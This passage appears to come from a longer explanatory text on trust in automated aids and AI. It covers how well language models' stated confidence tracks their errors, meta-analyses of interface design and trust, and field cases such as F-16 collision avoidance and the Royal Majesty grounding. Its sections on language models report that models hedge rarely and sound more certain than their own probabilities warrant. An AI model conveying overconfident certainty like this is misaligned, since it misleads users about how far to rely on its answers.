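The researchers measured discrimination with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

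| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's confidence in the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about their errors that the explanations left out. People who thought they knew a subject well judged the answers no better than those who didn't.

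In the second experiment, the researchers varied how sure an explanation sounded and how long it was. Long explanations, with a median length of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words. Short explanations made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". But the longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the analysis favoured the hypothesis of no difference.

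Wording that matched the model's confidence did help. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which an unsure explanation came with a low model probability, a fairly sure explanation with a medium one, or a sure explanation with a high one. In these cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing responses, so nobody used a model whose wording always matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more, as the students with SAM's meaningful voice may have done.

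Even with matched wording, people didn't answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. An error signal improves decisions only if the user has an alternative to the system's answer. The instructor pilots could use their own judgement when the icing aid was unsure, and the people with medical questions could search the internet.

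AUC can be converted to d' to compare these models with SAM. If the two bell curves have equal width, then

AUC = Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ gives the area under a standard normal curve to the left of a point. An AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a d' of about 0.95, and 0.59 to about 0.32. SAM's meaningful voice led to a d' of 4.54, an AUC of more than 0.99. Someone with no other information can't discriminate better than the signal does, so even perfectly honest wording from GPT-3.5 would have limited such a user to a d' of about 0.95.

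The user's own knowledge raises this limit. If that knowledge is independent of the signal and the user combines the two optimally, the combined d' is the square root of the sum of their squared d' values. A user who could reach 0.57 alone would reach √(0.57² + 0.95²) ≈ 1.11 with the signal.

The three models are several generations old, and newer ones may be better at detecting their own errors. But this doesn't help users if the models' answers don't express any doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews work by Ulmer and colleagues (2025), who found that models rarely hedge because they tend to favour helpful and decisive answers. It also cites research from 2023 in which models reported an average confidence of 94% across tasks, whatever the quality of their explanations. Users can't tell right answers from wrong ones by reported confidence if it is nearly always this high.

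Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a model's text can sound more certain than its probabilities warrant. First, companies train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* adds that raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. Second, a model writes its explanation after its answer, and the most probable continuation is text that supports that answer.

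*Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes a training method by Eikema and colleagues (2025), Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, that made a model's hedges better calibrated. Such a method can bring the wording closer to the model's confidence, but it doesn't help with errors the model is confident about.

### When the signal is wrong

An imperfect signal can warn about a right answer or fail to warn about a wrong one. A designer can make one of these mistakes rarer, but the other more common, by changing the confidence level below which the system gives a warning.

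Suppose an aid is right in 70 of 100 cases, as in the earlier worked example, and its confidence has an AUC of 0.75, like GPT-3.5's. The table shows what happens if the aid warns rarely, moderately or often.

| How often the aid warns | Wrong answers with a warning (of 30) | Right answers with a warning (of 70) | Wrong answers among those without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 6 | 3 | 24 of 91 (26%) |
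| Moderately | 20 | 21 | 10 of 59 (17%) |
| Often | 27 | 44 | 3 of 29 (10%) |

The absence of a warning is poor evidence that an answer is right. With moderate warnings, about one in six answers without a warning is still wrong. With rare warnings, 26% of them are wrong, only slightly below the 30% error rate for all answers.

Suppose that users originally accepted 15 of the 30 wrong answers and caught the rest through their own scepticism. The designers then add warnings, and users stop checking any answer that comes without one. They now accept 24 wrong answers with rare warnings and 10 with moderate warnings. If users stop checking like this, a signal reduces accepted errors only if it catches more errors than the users did.

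People sometimes rely on a signal instead of checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty cues for individual tokens (the words or parts of words that a model writes), for the relations an answer states, and for the answer as a whole. Cues about relations made people click fewer links and search the web less, and people reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. If the cues are wrong, people who check less might miss the error.

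Token cues increased people's agreement with the AI without improving their ability to detect errors, possibly because warnings on a few words make the rest look safer than they are. Cues about relations and about whole answers reduced people's confidence in their own final answers, but token cues did not.

Too many warnings also cause problems. In the table's example with frequent warnings, 44 of the 71 warnings are on correct answers. A user who rejects every answer with a warning makes only 53 appropriate decisions, compared with 70 for a user who accepts every answer. Users may also start to ignore the warnings, including the 27 that are justified. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Radensky and colleagues in which a music recommender's confidence signals varied in accuracy. Accurate signals increased trust most without encouraging people to rely on the recommender too much,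 though people could still rely on it too little.

An imperfect signal is more useful for deciding what to check than what to reject. Rejecting every answer with a moderate warning gives 69 appropriate decisions, one fewer than accepting everything. But a user who has a reliable way to check answers, and time to check 41 of them, would find 20 of the 30 errors by checking those with a warning, compared with about 12 by choosing at random.

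The most dangerous errors may be those where one fault affects both the advice and the signal. Suppose a car's camera system registers a white truck as open sky. If the car estimates its confidence from the same image, it may show full confidence as it drives towards the truck. A driver who has learned from hundreds of accurate displays that high confidence means safety has less reason to look up than one who never had a display. A separate sensor might still detect the truck and expose the error.

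## Meta-analyses of design features and trust

Most experiments on faces, politeness, explanations and controls tested one system on a few dozen or a few hundred people, so an unusual sample or choice of task could have produced some of their results. In a meta-analysis, researchers convert the results of many studies to effect sizes and average them, usually giving larger studies more weight. One such effect size is d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Another is r, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things show no linear relation.

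If d is 0.5, a randomly chosen person who used the feature has about a 64% chance of reporting more trust than a randomly chosen person who didn't. This d is different from d', which measures discrimination.

Pooling experiments can reveal effects that small experiments miss. Suppose eight experiments each compare two groups of 15 people and find a d of 0.4. With groups this small, d has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so a reviewer who counted significant results would find none. But the average of all eight has a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.65, which excludes zero.

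### Faces on interfaces

*A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism* (Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen, 2007) compared interfaces with and without a humanlike figure. It summarised 46 studies informally and pooled 25 statistically. Adding a face explained only about 2.5% of the variation in results. This is equivalent to an r of about 0.16 (the square root of 0.025), or a d of about 0.32 if the two groups are the same size.

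The effects were significantly larger on questionnaire and interview answers than on behaviour such as task performance and memory. Adding a face had a larger effect than making the figure behave more realistically.

Later articles don't always report these results clearly. Carter and colleagues give the same figure, 2% of the variation, for both ratings and behaviour, although Yee and colleagues found a significant difference between the two. Rounding may hide some of the difference, since 1.5% and 2.4% both round to 2%.

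In the diabetes experiment, the picture of the doctor raised younger adults' trust ratings by about 0.9 standard deviations, nearly three times the pooled effect. The effect may have been larger partly because the picture suggested expertise, but small experiments also produce large effects by chance more often than large ones do.

Even the pooled effect may be larger than the effect a face has outside the laboratory. According to Carter and colleagues, Yee and colleagues worried that participants might have been behaving as they thought the experimenters wanted. Participants who see a face on a screen in a laboratory can easily guess that the study is about the face.

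### Robots, automation and AI

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) compared how trust relates to a robot's performance, including its reliability, failure rate and false alarms, and to its other attributes, including its personality, how humanlike it was and how close it was to the person. The researchers found 29 empirical papers from 1996 to 2010. Ten had usable correlations and eleven had usable comparisons between groups.

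*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended this work from robots to all automation. It used 164 effects from 30 studies that compared groups and 63 correlations from 16 studies. The overall effect across all influences on trust was g = 0.48, where g is d corrected for small samples. The overall correlation was 0.34.

The table lists the pooled effects most relevant to design and reliability. The d values in brackets are converted from r, assuming two groups of equal size.

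| Source | Feature | Outcome | Number of studies | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yee and colleagues | Face added to an interface | Ratings and behaviour | 25 in the whole analysis | r ≈ 0.16 (d ≈ 0.32) | – |
| Hancock and colleagues | Robot attributes, group comparisons | Mostly rated trust | 8 | d = 0.47 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Hancock and colleagues | Robot attributes, correlations | Mostly rated trust | 5 | r = 0.03 (d ≈ 0.06) | −0.09 to 0.15 |
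| Hancock and colleagues | Robot performance, group comparisons | Mostly rated trust | 2 | d = 0.71 | – |
| Hancock and colleagues | Robot performance, correlations | Mostly rated trust | 5 | r = 0.34 (d ≈ 0.72) | 0.25 to 0.43 |
| *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* | All features of the automation, group comparisons | Trust | 30 in the whole analysis | g = 0.53 | – |
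| *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* | All features of the automation, correlations | Trust | 16 in the whole analysis | r = 0.41 (d ≈ 0.90) | – |

The figures for automation combine every feature of the system, so they can't show how design compares with reliability. Hancock and four colleagues updated the robot analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021). They again grouped the influences on trust by person, robot and context, and found further significant influences in each group.

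*Trust in AI* (Hancock, 2021), a presentation to the US National Academies, describes a meta-analysis of trust in AI that Hancock did with Kaplan, Kessler and Brill. Both reliability and humanlike features predicted trust. Hancock called reliability critical but described the rigorous research on trust in AI as "threadbare".

### How much more reliability matters

Reliability was more strongly related to trust than design was in both sets of robot results. In the group comparisons, performance had about one and a half times as large an effect on trust as attributes did. In the correlations, attributes had almost no relation to trust. Hancock and colleagues conclude that performance is the largest current influence on trust in robots.

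The ranking is plausible, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that their group comparisons of performance come from only two studies. Their estimate for characteristics of the human user, −0.02, also came from two studies. Five years later, the estimate for human characteristics in the analysis of all automation was 0.49. Some of that change may reflect the wider range of systems, but the change is still a reason not to put much weight on an average of two studies.

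The studies also disagreed with one another more than the intervals suggest. For robot attributes, the effects had a variance of 0.25 between studies. Sampling error, the chance variation that comes from testing a limited number of people, accounted for only 0.07 of this. The published interval seems to allow for sampling error alone, since

0.47 ± 1.96 × √(0.07 / 8)

gives 0.29 to 0.65, almost exactly the interval in the table. Using the full variance of 0.25 instead gives roughly 0.12 to 0.82, which includes the pooled effect of performance.

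The correlations between performance and trust varied even more, with a variance of 0.43. The same calculation widens their interval from 0.25–0.43 to about −0.23 to 0.91. These figures are rough because five studies are too few to measure variance well. Still, with intervals this wide, the correlations don't establish that performance matters more than attributes.

Effects also differ so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular robot. After subtracting sampling error, Hancock and colleagues estimate that the effects of attributes have a variance of 0.19, or a standard deviation of about 0.44. If the true effects follow a bell curve around the average of 0.47, about one in seven would be negative, with the attribute lowering trust. That would fit Pinney's finding that people trusted a small robot less with a human face than with a cartoon one.

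As in the single experiments, the comparison also depends on how large a difference in reliability the researchers chose to test. If trust rises by 0.2 standard deviations for every 10 percentage points of reliability, comparing aids that are right 70% and 90% of the time gives a d of 0.4, while comparing 40% with 90% gives a d of 1.

It would be more useful for designers to know how much trust changes with each 10-point change in reliability. For example, if a 10-point increase raised trust by 0.2 standard deviations and adding a face raised it by 0.3, the face would raise trust ratings as much as a 15-point increase in reliability. A designer would then know how large a drop in reliability the face could mask.

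### Different meanings of trust

Researchers who pool studies of trust have to decide which measures count as trust. Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, note that researchers define and measure trust in very different ways and use related terms interchangeably. Researchers may count a child as trusting a robot because the child likes it or because the child believes what it says, though a cute face might affect only the liking.

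Many studies may also leave out the vulnerability that makes trust necessary. In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues point out that researchers often overlook vulnerability even though they define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. If a friendly appearance matters less when people have something to lose, averaging many low-stakes studies will overstate its effect when the stakes are high.

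Almost all the robot studies that Hancock and colleagues pooled measured trust by asking people about it once, after a particular interaction. Pooling such studies can't show whether a robot's face loses its effect as people learn how the robot performs, or whether the face makes people rely on the robot more. Hancock and colleagues warn that people's reported trust doesn't always match their behavior, and recommend measuring both.

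Combining trust ratings with measures of behaviour can hide differences between them. If adding a face raises trust ratings by 0.4 standard deviations and leaves reliance unchanged, weighting the two equally gives an effect of 0.2, which describes neither. Yee and colleagues avoided this by also analysing ratings and behaviour separately.

Later research has often shown the same gap between ratings and behaviour. Carter and colleagues describe an investment game in which people preferred computer partners with more realistic faces but entrusted no more money to them. They also cite experiments with a bomb disposal robot, a drone that searched for potholes and an industrial robot, in which humanlike features had no detectable effect on behaviour. But counting null results can mislead, as in the eight invented experiments above, because each experiment may have been too small to detect a modest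 effect.

### Missing studies

Pooling studies reduces chance error, but it doesn't remove a bias the studies share, such as selective publication. If journals mostly accept significant results, the published effects will be too large on average, and adding more published studies won't correct the overestimate.

Selective publication can also distort the comparison between design and reliability. Suppose that the true effect of a face is 0.3 and the true effect of a large difference in reliability is 0.7. Many researchers test each one with two groups of 15 people, and journals publish only the results that are significant in the expected direction:

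| | Face | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| True effect (d) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Share of experiments that journals publish | About 11% | About 45% |
| Average published effect (d) | About 0.9 | About 1.0 |

The true effect of reliability on trust is more than twice that of the face, but the two look almost equal in the published experiments. Publishing only significant results inflates small effects most, because a small effect reaches significance in a small experiment only when chance greatly exaggerates it. Larger experiments would greatly reduce this distortion, since they can detect a modest effect even when chance exaggerates it little.

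Researchers can partly guard against publication bias by searching for unpublished work. For the 2011 robot analysis, Hancock and colleagues searched dissertations and army technical reports as well as journals, and asked experts for studies they had missed. The later analysis of AI included only articles from peer-reviewed journals or conference proceedings. This rule may exclude badly run experiments, but it also excludes unpublished null results.

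The same criteria excluded studies of vulnerable groups, such as medical patients and people under 18. The average may therefore be a poor guide to how sick people, who may have more at stake than healthy students, would respond to a reassuring medical chatbot.

### Averages that treat more trust as better

Hancock and colleagues scored every effect so that a positive number meant more trust, whether or not that trust was warranted. They mention an armed robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field, because malfunctions had caused unexpected movements and they didn't trust it to operate safely. A new design that gained the soldiers' trust without fixing the malfunctions would have produced a large positive effect and put them in danger.

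Averages of this kind can make a harmful feature look better than a helpful one. Suppose a friendly face raises trust in both reliable and unreliable aids by 0.3 standard deviations. A display of each aid's record appropriately raises trust in reliable aids by 0.5 and lowers trust in unreliable ones by 0.5. If half the studies of each feature use reliable aids, the pooled effect is 0.3 for the face and 0 for the display, so someone who chose features by their pooled effect would pick the face.

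The display's average also depends on which aids researchers happened to test. If eight studies in ten use reliable aids, its pooled effect becomes

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.3

which is exactly the same as the face's. Nothing about the display has changed, and the two features still do very different things. Researchers could separate them by pooling the effects for reliable and unreliable aids separately, but this requires enough studies of each kind.

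Hancock warns in his presentation that designers could use the model of trust in AI to increase trust "even in malevolent systems". The model identifies what makes people trust a system, so it is equally useful to companies promoting good or bad products.

To find out whether users could spot an aid's individual errors, researchers would need to pool each feature's effect on how often people accept correct advice and on how often they accept wrong advice. Dividing studies by the aid's reliability wouldn't show this. A feature that raised both rates would resemble the friendlier face in the worked example, while one that raised acceptance of correct advice and lowered acceptance of wrong advice would resemble the error signal. The original experiments would have to record both rates.

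## Surveys and field studies

Laboratory and online experiments can hold a system's reliability fixed, but researchers learn little from them about everyday use. The experiments are short. Participants browsed Hsu and colleagues' Twitter feed for 60 seconds, and even Grishin and Gillan's website experiment lasted only four days. Many participants are students who risk little more than a small bonus. The features are also new to them, so a face or a slider may get more attention than it would after months of use.

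Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, note that the vast majority of studies of trust between people and machines are done in laboratories. Ekman (2020), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Automated Vehicles*, argues that driving simulators may lack the risk and uncertainty that make trust necessary. Surveys and field studies can reach real users, but researchers usually can't control how reliable the system is or who uses which design.

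### What people say about websites

In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002) had 2,684 people judge real websites. Charities recruited them in return for a $5 donation per person. Each participant visited two sites on the same subject, such as health or finance, chose the more credible one, and could comment on both. Two coders sorted the 2,440 comments by topic, and a third settled their disagreements.

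| Topic | Share of comments that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Visual design | 46.1% |
| Structure of the information | 28.5% |
| Focus of the information | 25.1% |
| Accuracy of the information | 14.3% |
| Who runs the site | 8.8% |
| Privacy policy | Less than 1% |

In an earlier poll, people said that a privacy policy was vital to a site's credibility. Fifteen health and finance experts judging the sites in their own fields cared far less about looks than the public did, and more about the quality of the information. This fits the idea that looks matter most to people who can't easily judge the content.

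The 46.1% is a share of comments, so it doesn't show how much looks affected anyone's choice. Someone might mention a site's colours but choose it for its reputation. Participants also had to compare two sites, and a difference in looks is the easiest one to spot. *How does Web Credibility Relate to Web Design?*, on the design blog Bokardo, objects that people only glanced at the sites, so looks were bound to dominate. Customers who had used a site for a year might talk more about whether its information was right.

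### Trust in a translation tool

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, studied trust in a system with no face, voice or persona. They showed 306 people English texts next to the output of a tool called TransLingo, which had supposedly translated the texts into Chinese and back. Some people saw simple stories, and others saw difficult passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. The output was either a paraphrase that ChatGPT-4 had made easy to read or a version that a researcher had revised to keep more of the original.

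| Measure | Simple text, easy version | Simple text, faithful version | Difficult text, easy version | Difficult text, faithful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original's content words (0 to 1) | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Rated quality (1 to 7) | 5.27 | 5.85 | 5.21 | 5.23 |
| Rated trust (0 to 10) | 6.70 | 7.43 | 6.73 | 6.57 |

The faithful version kept more of the original than the easy version did, by a similar margin for simple and difficult texts, but people trusted it more only when the text was simple. With the difficult text, they may have been unable to tell what the easy version had left out, even with the original in front of them. However, the texts also differed in genre, length and age. The researchers tested the two versions in separate periods between August 2023 and February 2025, so some of the difference may reflect people's changing experience of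 AI.

Mao and colleagues then fitted a path model, a set of equations that links the ratings in an assumed order. Each path coefficient estimates how many standard deviations one rating rises when another is one standard deviation higher, with the other predictors in that equation held constant.

| Path | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Translation quality → perceived intelligence | 0.77 |
| Perceived intelligence → perceived humanness | 0.65 |
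| Perceived intelligence → trust | 0.29 |
| Perceived humanness → trust | 0.67 |
| Trust → willingness to share personal information | 0.36 to 0.57, depending on the topic |

According to the model, the total association between intelligence and trust is 0.29 + 0.65 × 0.67 ≈ 0.73, and about 60% of it is indirect, through humanness. This is weak evidence about how a humanlike feature such as a face would affect trust, because the questions about humanness and trust may largely have measured the same opinion. The humanness questions covered how smart the tool seemed and how well it could understand, anticipate and plan, while the trust questions were mostly about its accuracy. A person who thinks a translation tool understands context will naturally expect accurate translations, and the estimated correlation between humanness and trust was 0.87.

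### Why path models can't show direction

The arrows in a path model come from the researchers' theory. People who think a tool is intelligent may trust it more, but people who already trust it may also rate it as more intelligent. The same data often fit both accounts equally well. Take three of the ratings in the translation study and suppose that quality affects intelligence, which affects trust. The model then implies that quality and trust correlate at

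0.77 × 0.73 ≈ 0.56

Reversing both arrows, so that trust affects perceived intelligence and perceived intelligence affects perceived quality, gives an implied correlation of 0.77 × 0.73, which is also 0.56. The correlations therefore can't show which order is right, and Mao and colleagues say that their paths do not establish cause or sequence.

In a survey of 552 drivers, those who thought automated cars were more transparent and technically competent trusted them more. In the survey's model, trust lowers perceived risk, but drivers may also trust the cars because they see little risk. The survey also measured how transparent drivers thought the cars were rather than what a display shows, and someone who likes automated cars may call them transparent without understanding how they work.

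Answers to one questionnaire also tend to correlate because each person gives all of their answers in one sitting. If a habit of giving high scores to everything accounts for 30% of the variation in each of two otherwise unrelated ratings, the ratings will correlate at 0.30. A larger sample makes the estimate of this correlation more precise but doesn't remove the correlation.

Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring the design directly, for example by counting the steps a task takes, and by asking about trust on another day. To show that the design causes the trust, they still have to rule out other differences between the people who use each design, ideally by assigning designs at random.

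### Fighter pilots and a system that takes over

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up, and returns control to the pilot. Pilots can switch the system off. Unlike most laboratory participants, they risk their lives if they trust it too much or too little.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about an automated system that prevents crashes. The pilots' trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms, and also on how reliably it prevented crashes. Two design features also helped. The head-up display shows two chevrons that move together as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act, which helps pilots anticipate it. The system also levels the wings and pulls up sharply, as pilots learn to do in training.

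Reliability and etiquette are hard to separate here. Pilots consider the system a nuisance if it pulls up while they still feel in control, even if the aircraft was heading for the ground. The developers therefore had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they were no longer comfortable waiting, and used the results to set when the system would act. Like Parasuraman and Miller's patient engine aid, the system had to avoid interrupting people who were already dealing with the problem.

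Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises three years of surveys and interviews with operational F-16 pilots. (AFRL is the Air Force Research Laboratory.)

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

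In the first year, early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with the system off, so unit policy could determine whether pilots relied on it, regardless of what they thought of it. An early save raised trust considerably. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions one such save, when the system kept an F-16 from hitting the ground in Syria. By the second year, performance was the main influence on trust, and Lyons calls the videotaped rescue of a student pilot the tipping point.

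Pilots already liked the chevrons in the first year, when trust was moderate at best, so the chevrons alone can't explain the later rise in trust. They may have helped pilots learn how the system behaved, but the study had no comparison group without chevrons. Engineers also improved the system using the researchers' findings. Pilots received more training and practised with a related function that lets them trigger the recovery themselves. These changes could all have raised trust, and the smaller samples in later years may have included fewer sceptics.

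Interviews from the first year suggest that pilots' trust was mostly appropriate. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, found that pilots kept a healthy scepticism, based their trust partly on the system's performance, and blamed its faults on hardware problems. Like the explanations in Dzindolet's experiments, blaming the hardware could preserve trust after an error, but it helps pilots only if the hardware was at fault.

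Ho and colleagues found that the chevrons could also change how pilots fly, and Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots might use them to fly closer to the ground. By the third year, the chevrons had become part of training and operations for strafing (attacking ground targets from low altitude). Pilots had found a use for them beyond anticipating the automation, though this doesn't show that they took more risks.

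The chevrons show when the system is about to act, not when it is wrong. If the system misjudged the terrain, the chevrons could be wrong too.

### Driving style

An automated car's driving style can also show passengers what it is about to do. A car that slows down well before a crossing shows a passenger that it has probably detected the pedestrian, while one that brakes late may stop just as safely but leave the passenger unsure. Ekman and colleagues studied driving style as a source of trust in a 2019 paper, which is included in Ekman's thesis. They tested seven everyday traffic situations using a "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly does what participants think a machine is doing.

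Driving style affected trust, mainly by changing how well people could predict the car's next action. This fits the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model's emphasis on prediction, although a car's normal behaviour is easier to predict than its errors. People also responded to how respectful the driving seemed, much as they might with a considerate human driver. Trust also depended on the traffic situation, including how difficult and risky it seemed.

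Participants in a field study experience real movement, which a static simulator can't provide. But they may assume that the researchers won't let them come to harm, so they may react less strongly to risk than people would on a public road.

### Whether design effects last

Ekman divides trust in automated cars into four phases: before the first ride, while people learn how the car performs, after they have learned this in one context, and after the context changes. The effect of driving style appeared in the second phase. It might weaken in the third, because people then know what the car will do, and return in the fourth, for example when a driver used to the car on motorways first takes it into a city.

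Trust can also grow without any change in design. *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of Tesla drivers, found that trust in the driving aids Autopilot and Summon rose over time regardless of drivers' experience. Drivers whose cars had behaved unexpectedly trusted Autopilot less. Trust was higher among people who found the systems easy to learn and used them often. Ease of learning may encourage trust, but drivers who trust a system also use it more, which gives them more chance to learn it.

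Average trust can rise because dissatisfied users leave. If 50 drivers rate their trust at 7 and another 50 rate it at 3, the average is 5. If 30 of the less trusting drivers then stop using the system, the average among those who remain rises to about 5.9, although nobody's rating has changed. To avoid this error, researchers have to follow the same people over time and keep surveying those who stop using the system.

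Years of use also don't guarantee much experience of the events that matter. If activations of the collision-avoidance system happened to pilots at random, a 34% share with at least one implies an average of only about 0.42 activations per pilot:

−ln(1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.42

In the earlier calculation about attractive and plain systems, the gap in expected accuracy after n cases was 2 / (10 + n), which starts at 20 percentage points and is still about 19 after 0.42 cases. On those assumptions, pilots' own experience of activations would hardly have reduced the effect of a first impression. Most pilots must have learned about the saves from other pilots, videos and training.

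Pilots learn much faster whether the system activates needlessly, because every ordinary flight provides evidence. After 200 flights without a needless activation, the same formula gives a gap of about 1 point. A reassuring display could therefore soon stop affecting whether pilots expect false alarms but still affect whether they expect the system to rescue them. The same may be true of a car's automatic emergency brakes, which most drivers rarely need.

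Field researchers could test whether a display's effect on trust lasts by randomly assigning users of the same system to different displays and following them for a year. They would have to ask about false alarms and rescues separately, because a single trust rating could hide an effect that had faded for one but persisted for the other.

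## Accidents, product names and regulators' findings

Accident investigators can't assign displays at random, but they can often reconstruct what one crew saw before something went wrong. Their reports are good evidence that a design can mislead trained people who have a lot to lose. It's hard to tell from these reports how often this happens, because nobody investigates the voyages on which a crew noticed the fault in time.

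### A ship that lost its satellite signal

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 and ran aground the next evening with 1,509 people on board. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board traced the accident to the GPS antenna cable, which separated about 52 minutes after departure. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot used these estimates and stopped correcting for wind and current.

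The ship drifted west until it hit a shoal near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought they were. The grounding injured nobody but cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. Lee and See say the ship was off course for 24 hours, but the times in the NTSB's account imply about 33.

As a warning, the receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the officers' console, and the installer had not connected it to a loud external alarm. The console's map still showed the ship on its planned track. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark.

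The autopilot had its own loud alarm, which sounded if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's estimate by more than 200 metres. The alarm was useless on the voyage because both devices were now estimating the position from the same compass and speed data, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The imagined car that mistakes a white truck for open sky has the same flaw.

The officers had learned to rely on that alarm. On earlier voyages, the GPS signal had sometimes dropped out for a few minutes. When it did, the small letters appeared, but the loud alarm usually sounded too and the map jumped around the screen, so officers could notice the failure without reading the letters. All the watch officers testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them on this voyage.

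The officers marked the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took it from the same receiver, so this check could not reveal an error in the map. They also had an independent radio navigation system, Loran-C. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. At the ship's average rate of drift, about half a mile an hour, they should have been roughly 14 miles apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. Like many accident reports, this one is weakened by having to rely partly on the memories of people who may be to blame.

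The officers also trusted the map over what they could see, and the NTSB describes them as "sailing the map display". The chief officer assumed that a radar target was the buoy he expected, because it appeared in the right place on the map. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the expected one. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. He took no action when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead.

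The NTSB's statement of probable cause cites design along with the officers' overreliance, the cruise line's poor training and the second officer's failure to act. The NTSB mentions that the officers may also have skipped cross-checks because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years. Their high trust may have been well calibrated over many voyages, but they had no noticeable signal that this voyage was different.

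The evidence that the warning's design contributed to the accident is strong, because investigators know what the warning did and where it was. The NTSB concluded that an alarm that sounded until someone silenced it would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. The effect of the map's realistic look is less clear. The NTSB thought the vivid display had biased the officers' decisions, but it based this partly on earlier research. Plain coordinates showing the same false position might have misled them just as badly.

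### What drivers infer from a name

Drivers can form expectations of an automated system from its name, before they see any display. Many cars now have a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, tested how the names of these systems affect what drivers think is safe to do while using them. In a telephone survey, 2,005 drivers each answered questions about two names, chosen at random from five.

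*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization, gives the main results of a study of the names of automated driving systems. Participants heard only the names, without the car brands or any description. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

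Chance probably doesn't explain the 15-point gap in the answers about taking hands off the wheel. About 800 people answered questions about each name, so a simple calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 20 points. But the survey doesn't fully isolate the effect of the name, because some people had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot and their answers may reflect its reputation. Researchers could avoid this by testing several invented names for one unfamiliar system.

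Taking one's hands off the wheel is also an imperfect measure of misunderstanding, because one of the five systems, Super Cruise, used a camera to check where drivers were looking and didn't warn them for letting go. Napping is a clearer sign of misunderstanding, since all five systems required an attentive driver.

People also misunderstand more modest names. Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* reports that 21% of people thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Traffic Jam Assist". In another survey, *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, drivers rated how 13 terms divided responsibility between person and vehicle. For several terms, their ratings didn't match the technical definitions.

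These surveys measured expectations, not trust ratings or reliance. What people tell an interviewer about whether texting is safe might not match what they do while driving. Teoh claims only that a name is one piece of information about a system and can't teach people how to use it.

### Whether driving corrects a first impression

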